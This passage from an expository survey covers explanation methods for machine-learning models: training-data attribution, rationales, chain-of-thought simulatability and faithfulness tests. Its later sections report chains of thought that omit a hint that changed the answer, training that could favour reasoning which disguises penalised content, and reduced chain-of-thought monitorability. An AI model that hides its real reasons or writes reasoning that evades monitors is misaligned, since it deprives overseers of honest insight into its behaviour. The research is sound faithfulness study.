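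In an explanation, a list of neighbours is therefore a poor substitute for a list of influential documents. Schoenegger and Roth suggest combining methods from different families to get a fuller picture. Another approach is to look for a representation in which distance tracks influence. According to *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), a representation designed for this purpose outperformed leading gradient methods, including one that needs 48 times as much storage. However, a representation tuned to predict influence no longer simply shows how the model encodes the input.

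### Models that predict through their neighbours

A more radical answer to the objection that neighbours need not have caused the prediction is to build a model in which they do. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) replaces the network's usual final step with a weighted vote of the training examples, in which closer examples have more weight. The full list of weights then completely explains that step. Often a short list is enough, because the remaining examples have too little weight to change the prediction, whatever their labels.

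Dong and colleagues do this with a network that someone has already trained. They compare it to a feature attribution whose scores add up to the output. Here the scores belong to training examples, and the prediction is their weighted sum of labels:

$$\hat p_c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]$$

The indicator 𝟏[yᵢ = c] is 1 if training example i has label c and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the k nearest neighbours each have weight 1/k and all other examples have weight 0. If seven of ten neighbours are cats and three are dogs, the sum is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so the method predicts "cat".

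On digits and clothing, this classifier was often slightly more accurate than the original ResNet18, and the middle layers worked best. On CIFAR-10 it matched the original at layers 16 and 19 but was much worse at layer 15. The number of neighbours made little difference. However, Dong and colleagues compared only the accuracy of the two classifiers, and equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes. When the two disagree on an input, the neighbours would explain a prediction that the original network did not make.

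Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, take the representations from a trained language model and fit a simple classifier to them, such as nearest neighbours, a decision tree, or a method that groups the training data into a few clusters and uses the label of the closest one. They point out that the training examples this classifier uses faithfully explain its own predictions, not those of the original model. A bank that wanted to give rejected applicants this kind of explanation would therefore have to make its decisions with the new classifier.

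The simple classifiers usually lose little accuracy. Su and colleagues tested three language models on detecting toxic statements and on natural-language inference. Using nearest neighbours changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.0 percentage points, and the worst result for any of the simple classifiers was a loss of 2.8 points, for clusters on inference. But only about a quarter of the statements in the toxicity data are toxic, so a classifier can miss more of them without losing accuracy overall. With the representations of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, nearest neighbours raised accuracy by 1.0 point while the share of toxic statements caught fell from 73.9 to 68.3 per cent.

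A faithful explanation can also be long. If the classifier uses 50 neighbours, the full explanation has 50 examples. Showing only the closest five is easier on the reader but leaves out most of the vote, and the majority label among those five may differ from the majority label among all 50. Classifying with fewer neighbours shortens the full explanation but may reduce accuracy.

Su and colleagues also searched for a set of training examples whose removal would change a given decision, which could help someone contest it. Using nearest neighbours, they found such a set for every test input, whereas earlier methods for linear classifiers found one for about 27 per cent of the toxicity inputs and less than 1 per cent of the inference inputs. But the sets were typically large, with a median for toxicity of 211 out of roughly 7,000 training examples.

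In this test, Su and colleagues removed the 211 examples only from the final vote. The language model had already been trained on them and stayed fixed. Retraining it without them would have shifted all the representations and might have changed the decision. The explanation also leaves the encoder as opaque as before. It can be true that the classifier called a statement toxic because most of its nearest neighbours were toxic, but this doesn't explain why the encoder placed those neighbours nearby. Dong and colleagues suggest adding feature attributions to the examples in future work. An attribution applied to the distance could score the words that brought two statements close together.

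## What can a written explanation say that a feature attribution cannot?

With influential examples and nearest neighbours, the reader has to work out what the examples have in common. Han and colleagues, for instance, had to think of word overlap before they could measure it. A written explanation can name the pattern. But "textual explanation" can mean four different things, one of which is a feature attribution in another format.

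### Four kinds of text for one answer

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which a language model reads a passage and is asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. According to the relevant sentence, the British engineer Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented his engine in 1805. The model answers "Arthur Woolf".

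An extractive rationale for this answer could be the clause about the patent, copied from the passage. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested models that produce such rationales with two networks. A selector reads the whole input and keeps part of it, and a predictor then answers from that part alone. Keeping a word is a yes-or-no choice, which gives no gradient to train on, so the selector learns by trial and error from how well the predictor does, or from spans marked by people. The alternative is to compute a feature attribution for an ordinary model and keep the highest-scoring words.

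Hong and Roth get a free-text rationale by prompting the model to answer and then justify its answer from the passage in one to three sentences. Here the model wrote that Woolf had patented his engine in 1805, "directly linking him to the patent". They get a chain of thought by prompting the model to reason step by step before it answers. The chain of thought was almost the same sentence but ended with "not 1804".

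The order matters because each token that a language model writes depends on those before it. If x is the input, y the answer and e the explanation, the probabilities are

$$\underbrace{p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,y)}_{\text{reason after the answer}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{p(e\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,e)}_{\text{chain of thought}}$$

A reason the model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it did.

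The remaining kind of written explanation restates an attribution in prose and adds no information about the model. Hong and Roth used MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage, observes how the output changes, and computes scores with an approximation to SHAP. It scores sentences first, then the words within the highest-scoring sentence. One fixed template inserts the highest-scoring word into a sentence, such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'." Another quotes the highest-scoring sentence in full. Hong and Roth also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the selected evidence as fluent prose without adding facts.

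### A highlight is an attribution with a cut-off

An extractive rationale made from attribution scores contains less information than the scores themselves. DeYoung and colleagues made such rationales by keeping the k highest-scoring words, where k was the average length of the spans that people had marked in the same dataset. The resulting highlight is easier to read than the attribution but omits the sizes of the scores.

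The two-network design does guarantee that the predictor used only the highlighted text, so DeYoung and colleagues regard these rationales as faithful by construction. But it doesn't explain why the selector kept those words. The selector reads the whole input, so it could even predict the answer itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by keeping a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. The design can also reduce accuracy. On film reviews, the best two-network model had an F1 score (a summary of precision and recall) of 0.920, compared with 0.970 for a model that read the entire review. On a fact-checking task there was no loss.

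For rationales without such a guarantee, researchers usually measure faithfulness by deleting words. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for input x, and let r be the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where x∖r is the input with the rationale removed. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model ought to lose confidence without its evidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the rationale alone ought to produce nearly the same prediction. Suppose a model labels the review "A superb and moving film" as positive with a probability of 0.95, and deleting words gives the following (invented) results:

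| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| superb, moving | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

"Superb" is enough for the prediction but isn't all of the evidence, since "moving" supports the label just as well when "superb" is gone.

The results depend on the cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. They compared three ways of scoring words on seven datasets. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, had the highest comprehensiveness on six. But attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine words, agreed best with the human-marked spans on five. The words that most affected the output were often not the ones people would have chosen. *Evaluating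 and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found the same mismatch, since spans marked by people do not necessarily do well on either measure.

A basic weakness of both measures is that deleting words leaves ungrammatical fragments unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may change for that reason alone. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, describe a film review for which a model was more confident when given the fragment "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full sentence. Across their datasets, the average sufficiency of human-marked rationales was positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, a newer, similar model. They conclude that the score reflects how the remaining words affect the prediction more than how informative the rationale is.

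A developer can also game the measures. In one experiment in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a procedure designed to inflate the scores raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2.

### Relations, background knowledge and absence

Free text can go beyond highlighted words by stating how they are connected. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to explain the correct labels for about 570,000 sentence pairs from a natural-language inference dataset. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. The researchers also checked that each explanation contained words the worker had not highlighted, because a correct explanation has to connect the highlighted ones.

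In one pair, an adult "holds a stick" in the first sentence and walks away "empty-handed" in the second. An attribution might give both phrases high scores as evidence of a contradiction. The worker's explanation also gives the relation between them, which is that holding a stick means using one's hands, so they are not empty. (Some attribution methods score pairs of words. These could show that the two phrases work together, but not how.)

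*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) illustrates the difference with another pair of sentences. In one, a race dog runs on a track, and in the other, he runs around his yard. The written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither sentence contains this background knowledge. An attribution could highlight "track" and "yard", but only a reader who already knew the fact could make sense of the highlighting.

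Free text can also describe what an input lacks. In a third pair, a woman stands behind a child on a swing, and the second sentence describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral", because the first sentence doesn't establish that the woman is the child's mother. Attributions score the parts that an input has, and the first sentence has no word for this relationship. This is less of a problem for tables, where an applicant without collateral has a zero in the collateral column, and that zero can receive a score.

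A model that relies on a spurious correlation may also produce correct explanations less often than correct labels. In this dataset, the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the label, since words such as "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that saw only the second sentence. It predicted 66 of 100 labels correctly, but a network given the same input produced only about seven correct explanations. For networks of that time, a correct explanation was therefore much stronger evidence that the model had compared the two sentences than a correct label was. The evidence is probably weaker for today's language models, which write well enough to justify a correct label they reached by a shortcut.

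Camburu and colleagues also tried both orders of label and explanation. When a network chose the label before generating an explanation, its accuracy was 84.0 per cent, the same as without explanations, but only 35 per cent of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs were right. In the reverse order, one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from the explanation alone. This raised the share of correct explanations to 64 per cent but lowered accuracy to 81.7 per cent.

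An explanation is "right" here if it is true of the two sentences, even if it doesn't give the model's reason for its label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. But an explanation that doesn't record the model's reasoning might still help someone predict what the model will do.

### Predicting the answer to a second question

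Hong and Roth tested this for every kind of text in the Woolf example except the two-network rationales. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test on Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. They gave the first question and the model's answer to a judge, another language model called GPT-5-mini, and had it predict the model's answer to the second question. The judge then predicted again with an explanation of the first answer. A prediction is an exact match if it is the same as the model's actual answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

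The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points, for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Attributed sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attributed sentence plus its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
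| Attributed evidence, rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Attributed word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

For Llama, the chain of thought corrected 332 of the judge's predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong. Length does not explain the ranking, because the quoted sentences were slightly longer on average than the chains of thought. Chains of thought also helped much more than reasons written afterwards, even though the two are nearly identical in the Woolf example.

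For Llama, attribution picked out more useful sentences than chance would. Hong and Roth found that the attributed sentences raised exact matches by 16.9 points, while random sentences from the passage raised them by 4.5. Single words didn't help, whether attributed or random.

But the judge's instructions, which an appendix prints in full, do not include the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives the judge part of a text it has not seen, and that part may contain the answer to the second question. If the second question were when Woolf invented his method, the quoted sentence would supply the date, 1804. The rewritten version kept only the patent of 1805, and the word "Arthur" would not help. This could explain why rewriting removed most of the gain, even though GPT-4o-mini started from the same evidence. It also fits the finding that quoting three sentences instead of one raised the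 average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

The random sentences don't rule this out. People who write questions about a passage tend to return to the same few facts, and SQuAD's unanswerable questions are written to resemble answerable ones. A sentence that answers one question is therefore more likely than a random sentence to help with another. A stronger control would be the sentence that BM25 finds for the first question without using the model. If that sentence helped just as much, we could learn nothing about the model from the gain.

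However, access to the passage can't fully explain the gain. Adding the top word to the quoted sentence removed no information but cut the gain for Llama almost in half, so the wording must also have affected the judge. A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, gained only 3.9 points from the quoted sentences for Llama, and the same from the sentences with a word added, but it gained 17.9 points from chains of thought. The finding that chains of thought help most is therefore fairly secure, but the large gain from attributed sentences may be specific to GPT-5-mini.

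Hong and Roth also show a case in which a chain of thought helped. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the judge guessed 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. Free text can add this kind of information, whereas no highlighted word could have shown that the office was missing from the passage. But this is a fact about the passage, and anyone who had the passage could have checked it without an explanation.

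### Facts about the task and facts about the model

If a chain of thought helps mainly by describing the passage, another model's chain of thought should help almost as much. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the judge one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict a different model's answers. The table again gives the gain in exact matches.

| Model whose answers the judge predicts | With its own chain | With Llama's | With Mistral's | With Qwen's |
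|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.0 | – | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 | – | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 22.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 | – |

On average, another model's chain of thought improved predictions of a model's answers 91 per cent as much as the model's own chain did. The model's own chain did better in every comparison, but all except one of the differences were about two points or less, which could easily be chance with 1,204 pairs. By a different measure, which gives partial credit for shared words, Mistral's chain predicted Qwen's answers slightly better than Qwen's own did. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

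The transfer test may understate that smaller part. The three models read the same passages and presumably often gave the same answers for the same reasons. In those cases, an accurate description of one model's reasoning also fits the others, so the test would count it as information about the task.

In a further experiment, Hong and Roth used a predictor that could read the passage. They trained a smaller model, the student, to imitate each model's answers, either from the answers alone or with the explanations as well, and compared how often the two versions gave the same answers as the original model to new questions. Adding quoted sentences to the training changed agreement by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, as we would expect if those sentences had helped the judge mostly by showing it the passage. Adding chains of thought raised agreement by 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral,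 for which reasons written after the answer raised it by 4.3. However, access to the passage was not the only difference between the student and the judge, because the student received explanations only during training, while the judge was given one for each prediction.

There is better evidence that a model's own explanations contain some information about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, based on a short profile. Other language models then predicted the answer for a second profile that differed in at most two features. The predictors saw both profiles in full, so the explanation could not help by revealing a hidden part of the input. Mayne and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

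$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where A is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. If an explanation raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, the normalised gain would be a quarter. The actual gains were between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement.

Explanations from other models that had behaved the same way on the question helped less, even when those models were stronger. This comparison avoids much of the ambiguity in Hong and Roth's transfer test, because the models already agreed on the answer. The gains are smaller than those from chains of thought on SQuAD, but harder to attribute to the task alone.

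### What a language-model judge can miss

All of these results depend on language models as predictors, which may solve the task themselves and ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that text classifiers would give. They chose test inputs so that the classifiers were wrong on half of them, so always predicting the true label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they apparently shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding attributions or written rationales for a set of example inputs changed their scores little. Instructing them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

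A small gain may therefore mean that the judge didn't need or use the explanation. A large gain can also mislead, because the explanation may give away the answer. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best of the explanations they compared just named the model's predicted class. Written reasons are especially prone to this problem. In Camburu and colleagues' data, a network could recover the label from the explanation alone 97 per cent of the time. At test time, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore gives its simulated users only explanations made from input features. Hong and Roth avoid the simplest form of the problem by giving the judge an explanation for the first question and asking it to predict the answer to the second.

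A study with people is needed to find out whether they would benefit in the same way, and they would normally have the passage in front of them. SQuAD also tests only short answers from a given text, so the results may not carry over to tasks where a model relies on what it learned in training.

Hong and Roth also showed the judge only one kind of explanation at a time, so their study doesn't show whether a chain of thought complements an attribution. For Llama, the attributed sentence added 16.9 points and the chain of thought added 24.0. Together they might add no more than 24 if they corrected the same mistakes, or as much as 41 if they corrected different ones. They might also add less than either alone, just as the quoted sentence helped less when it came with a highlighted word.

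## Does a written explanation give the model's actual reasons?

In Hong and Roth's transfer test, another model's chain of thought was almost as useful for predicting a model's answers as the model's own. The other model's chain of thought couldn't have caused those answers, so a test of faithfulness has to examine what caused them, not only how well an explanation predicts them.

Fluent writing is little evidence that an explanation gives the model's actual reasons, because language models learn to write fluently however they produce their answers. In the first stage of training, the loss depends only on the probabilities that the network gives to the tokens of a text. Suppose one network lowers its estimate of a pneumonia patient's risk because she received intensive care, another lowers it because she has asthma, and both write "She received intensive care." If they give the same probability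 to every token, they have the same loss, so training does not favour the network whose explanation is true. In a later stage, developers usually reward responses that people rate highly. Raters can judge whether an explanation is clear and medically sensible, but they can't see the computation behind the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this stage could even favour reasoning that disguises content the ratings would penalise.

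A written explanation may still be accurate, but its fluency is not evidence that it gives the model's actual reasons. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) explain in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the model's real reasoning is usually unknown, so researchers change the input and see how the prediction changes.

### Adding a hint to the question

Turpin and colleagues made one such test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that points to option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a complete explanation would mention the hint. According to *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025), Turpin and colleagues found that chains of thought can omit the hint and justify a wrong answer on other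 grounds. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

The test is attractive because the researchers know one cause of the answer, the hint they added. But a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes switch even without the hint. Suppose 30 of 100 answers change to B when the hint is present, and 5 change to B when researchers ask again without it. The hint then caused only about 25 of the 30 switches, and accurate explanations of the other five would not mention it.

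It is also hard to decide what counts as acknowledging the hint. A chain of thought might repeat the hint and dismiss it, but still arrive at B. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the test out of its comparison of faithfulness measures because the results depend on how researchers identify an acknowledgement.

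Omitted causes matter a great deal to developers who read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought had become less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it was harder for an observer to use it to tell what the model was doing.

### Inserting a word that changes the prediction

Prompts rarely contain hints. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) looked for ordinary words that also change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second reads "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the answer to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But the new explanation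 was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention "blue".

They found such words in two ways. They inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. They also trained a second network, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label, and used it to insert words that fit a label the model had not chosen. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if an inserted word changed the prediction but did not appear in the explanation. The models were versions of T5-base, a small language model, trained to produce both labels and explanations. The table gives the highest total for each dataset, combining both kinds of insertion.

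| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the prediction | Of those, inserted word missing from the explanation | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language inference | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| Picking the sentence that defies common sense | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

As Atanasova and colleagues stress, these figures are not estimates of how often the explanations are unfaithful. The search tried at least 32 insertions per input and needed only one to succeed. If each insertion independently had a 2.5 per cent chance of changing the prediction without being mentioned in the explanation, at least one of 32 would succeed for 56 per cent of inputs. A longer search would raise that percentage. The middle column is more informative because it shows that when an inserted word did change the prediction, most explanations didn't mention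 it.

A manual check of 800 cases found no paraphrases of the inserted word, so the test does not appear to have missed synonyms. A harder objection is that an inserted word can change how the model uses the rest of the sentence, so that other words become the immediate cause of the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues hold that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, since the prediction changed when it was added. An explanation can also pass the test by repeating the whole input, which contains every inserted word. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the random version of the test, with 20 insertions per input, and still relies on string matching, so it may favour longer explanations.

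Their second test works in the opposite direction and builds a new input from the explanation. In one case, a model labelled a pair of sentences "neutral", with the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When Atanasova and colleagues gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it predicted "entailment". The stated reason therefore did not lead to the original label, even when the input contained nothing else. On natural-language inference, they could rebuild 39 to 45 per cent of inputs this way, and about a fifth of those gave a different prediction. That share was 23 to 40 per cent on the task of picking the sentence that defies common sense.

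They also compared small models that were given the predicted label before writing the explanation with small models that were not. Neither kind consistently gave more faithful explanations.

### Editing or removing the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight multiple-choice tasks, using 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

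In one question, 30 per cent of a population own at least one television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, so in this case the answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

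In another version, they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. Each version's score is roughly the share of answers that differ from the original answer, averaged over all the places where they cut the chain or added a mistake. The table covers six of the eight tasks.

| Task | Score, chain cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
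|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the final answer on more than 60 per cent of the algebra problems, but on fewer than 10 per cent of the questions in the three science tasks. On the science tasks, the answer was usually already settled before the model wrote its reasoning.

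The researchers made two further edits to test whether the chain of thought matters for reasons unrelated to its meaning. A longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy did not rise, so the extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of a chain of thought. They also had a language model reword the chain, in case the exact phrasing carried information that a reader would miss, and accuracy stayed about the same.

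If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed, the model did not need the text to reach it. But as Lanham and colleagues accept, the text may still correctly describe steps that the network carried out internally. A model that corrects the added mistake will also keep its answer, and the test then scores it as if it had not used its reasoning.

If the answer changes, the text affected it, but something else may have affected the text. Suppose a hint leads the model to write an argument for B that never mentions the hint, and the argument then leads it to answer B. Cutting the argument changes the answer, so the chain passes this test, but it fails the hint test because it leaves out the hint. The two tests can therefore disagree even when both results are correct.

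Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most of these tasks. The 2023 study used four-sentence chains, which are very different from the long ones that reasoning models write. But if a model uses its chain mainly for problems it cannot solve without one, better models may no longer need written reasoning for tasks that once required it.

### Reasoning that the answer needs

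This pattern is also a reason to trust chains of thought for hard problems more than justifications written after the answer, at least about the steps that the answer depends on. If a model cannot multiply 0.3 by 0.24 without writing it down, the product has to appear in the text, and a wrong product will usually lead to a wrong answer. An error in a justification written afterwards cannot change the answer already given.

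The algebra results fit this well. The logic results fit less well, because the answers depended on the written reasoning even though it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, the written reasoning changed some answers and made the model less accurate. Reasoning can therefore be the real cause of an answer even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

Researchers can also make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares an ordinary chain of thought with a method that splits a question into parts and has the model answer each one separately. When the researchers corrupted the written steps, the final answer changed more often with the separate parts than with the ordinary chain. This makes sense because a model that sees only one part of a question has less chance to settle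 on the final answer early.

The second part of the defence is that an incomplete explanation may still be true. If a lender rejects an applicant for low income and poor collateral, a letter that cites only her income leaves out a cause, but the cause it gives is real and she may be able to act on it. Some explanations that fail the hint or inserted-word test could be like this letter. In others, the stated reasons had no effect and the omitted cause alone determined the answer, as when a model argues for B but would not have chosen it without the hint. Neither test distinguishes the two cases, because both look for a missing cause and don't check the causes the text gives. To check those, researchers would need another experiment, such as changing the applicant's income and seeing whether the decision changes.

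### When one measure improves and another does not

If all these tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on OpenBookQA and LogiQA. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one test, and trained the model to prefer the most faithful chain. In half of the runs, the training contrasted this chain with the least faithful one. They then scored the trained model on the other tests.

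Four of the measures were Lanham's edits: cutting the chain of thought short, adding a mistake to it, replacing it with filler, and rewording it. Each score is how much the probability of the original answer falls after the edit. The score should be high for the first three edits and close to zero for rewording, which doesn't change the meaning.

A fifth measure, which Tutek and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the network instead of the text. For each written step, researchers train the network to unlearn the knowledge that the step uses, then ask the question again. Sun and colleagues scored a chain of T steps by the share of steps whose removal from the network changes the answer:

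$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[y^{(i)}\neq y\big]$$

where y is the original answer and y⁽ⁱ⁾ the answer after unlearning step i. This comes closer to testing the computation itself, but it covers only knowledge that the text states, so an unmentioned cause escapes it. It also works poorly for mathematics, because unlearning a number or an operator disrupts other calculations as well.

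Among the four text-edit measures, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Chance would give 36, so the measures seem related, but a gain on one doesn't reliably predict a gain on another. Training on the unlearning measure improved the text-edit measures more often, in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Training on a text-edit measure improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases.

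The scores for Llama 3.1 on OpenBookQA show how uneven the gains can be.

| Measure used in training | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Filler | Rewording (ideally 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Chain cut short | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Mistake added | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Rewording | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

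Before training, cutting the chain of reasoning short lowered the probability of the original answer by only about 12 percentage points. Training on filler improved this score more than training on shortened chains did. Training on added mistakes nearly doubled the score for added mistakes but moved the rewording score further from zero, and it worsened rewording in 8 of 12 cases across all models and datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two goals conflict because a model that reacts strongly to any change in its reasoning will also react to rewording. They got much larger gains by adding together the parameter changes of two trained models. Combining the models trained on shortened chains and on filler raised the shortened-chain score to 0.376 but moved the rewording score to −0.040.

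A written explanation can score higher after training simply because it supports the model's answer better. One OpenBookQA question asks for a good way to improve health and states that rest is good for health. Before training, one model chose the right option, a spa trip, but wrote that a spa's main benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest. This is an improvement, but it tells a reader little about what produced the answer. Most of the gains shared by several text-based measures were of this kind. According to Sun and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank had already argued that such tests are better understood as measures of whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

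Training also changes the model. If its answers come to depend more on its written reasoning, that reasoning explains the new model better but gives no new information about the old one. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures is valid, since there is no record of the true reasoning to compare them with. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also reports that faithfulness measures disagree substantially, enough to change which explanations a developer would select as the most faithful. Anyone who calls a model's explanations "faithful" therefore needs to name the test they used.

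### Correct information in the network, wrong information in the text

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) found that an explanation is not necessarily trustworthy even if the network's internal activations contain the right information while it writes the explanation. Looking for that information inside the network therefore does not replace these tests.

In their main experiment, a model reads a piece of program code, writes an explanation in prose, and then fills in tags for properties such as how the running time grows with the size of the input. The researchers added a small classifier that reads the average activation over the explanation and has to predict the correct tags. Training combined the usual loss on the text with the classifier's loss:

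$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{classifier}}$$

With twelve properties, the classifier recovered the right values 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 28.6 per cent without the added loss. In a further run with GPT-2, it was always right and the prose was fluent. But the prose gave the correct running time in only about 18 per cent of the examples the researchers reviewed, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three options. For a program that sorts a list, the tags correctly gave a running time that grows with the square of the list's length, but the prose began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave one that grows in proportion to the length.

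The failure is less surprising given that the researchers deliberately trained the models on code paired with explanations of other code, which rewarded mismatched explanations. The models were also tiny by current standards, so we cannot infer from the 18 per cent figure how often a commercial assistant misdescribes code. Raising λ from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the prose. The classifier became perfect within the first pass over the data, after which its loss had almost no gradient, and only the text loss rewarded particular words. The activations behind an explanation can contain information that the explanation omits, so a developer who wants correct text has to reward the text itself.

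### Checking a written reason against an attribution

A feature attribution doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, so it is a natural check on a written explanation, provided the attribution is the more faithful of the two.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared models' self-explanations directly with feature attributions in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They asked three open language models to classify texts and list the words that mattered most, and they also scored the words with attribution methods. They then masked the words each method chose, using as many words as people had marked in the same text, and counted how often the predicted label changed. The self-explanations were lists of words because there is no obvious way to mask a reason written in sentences.

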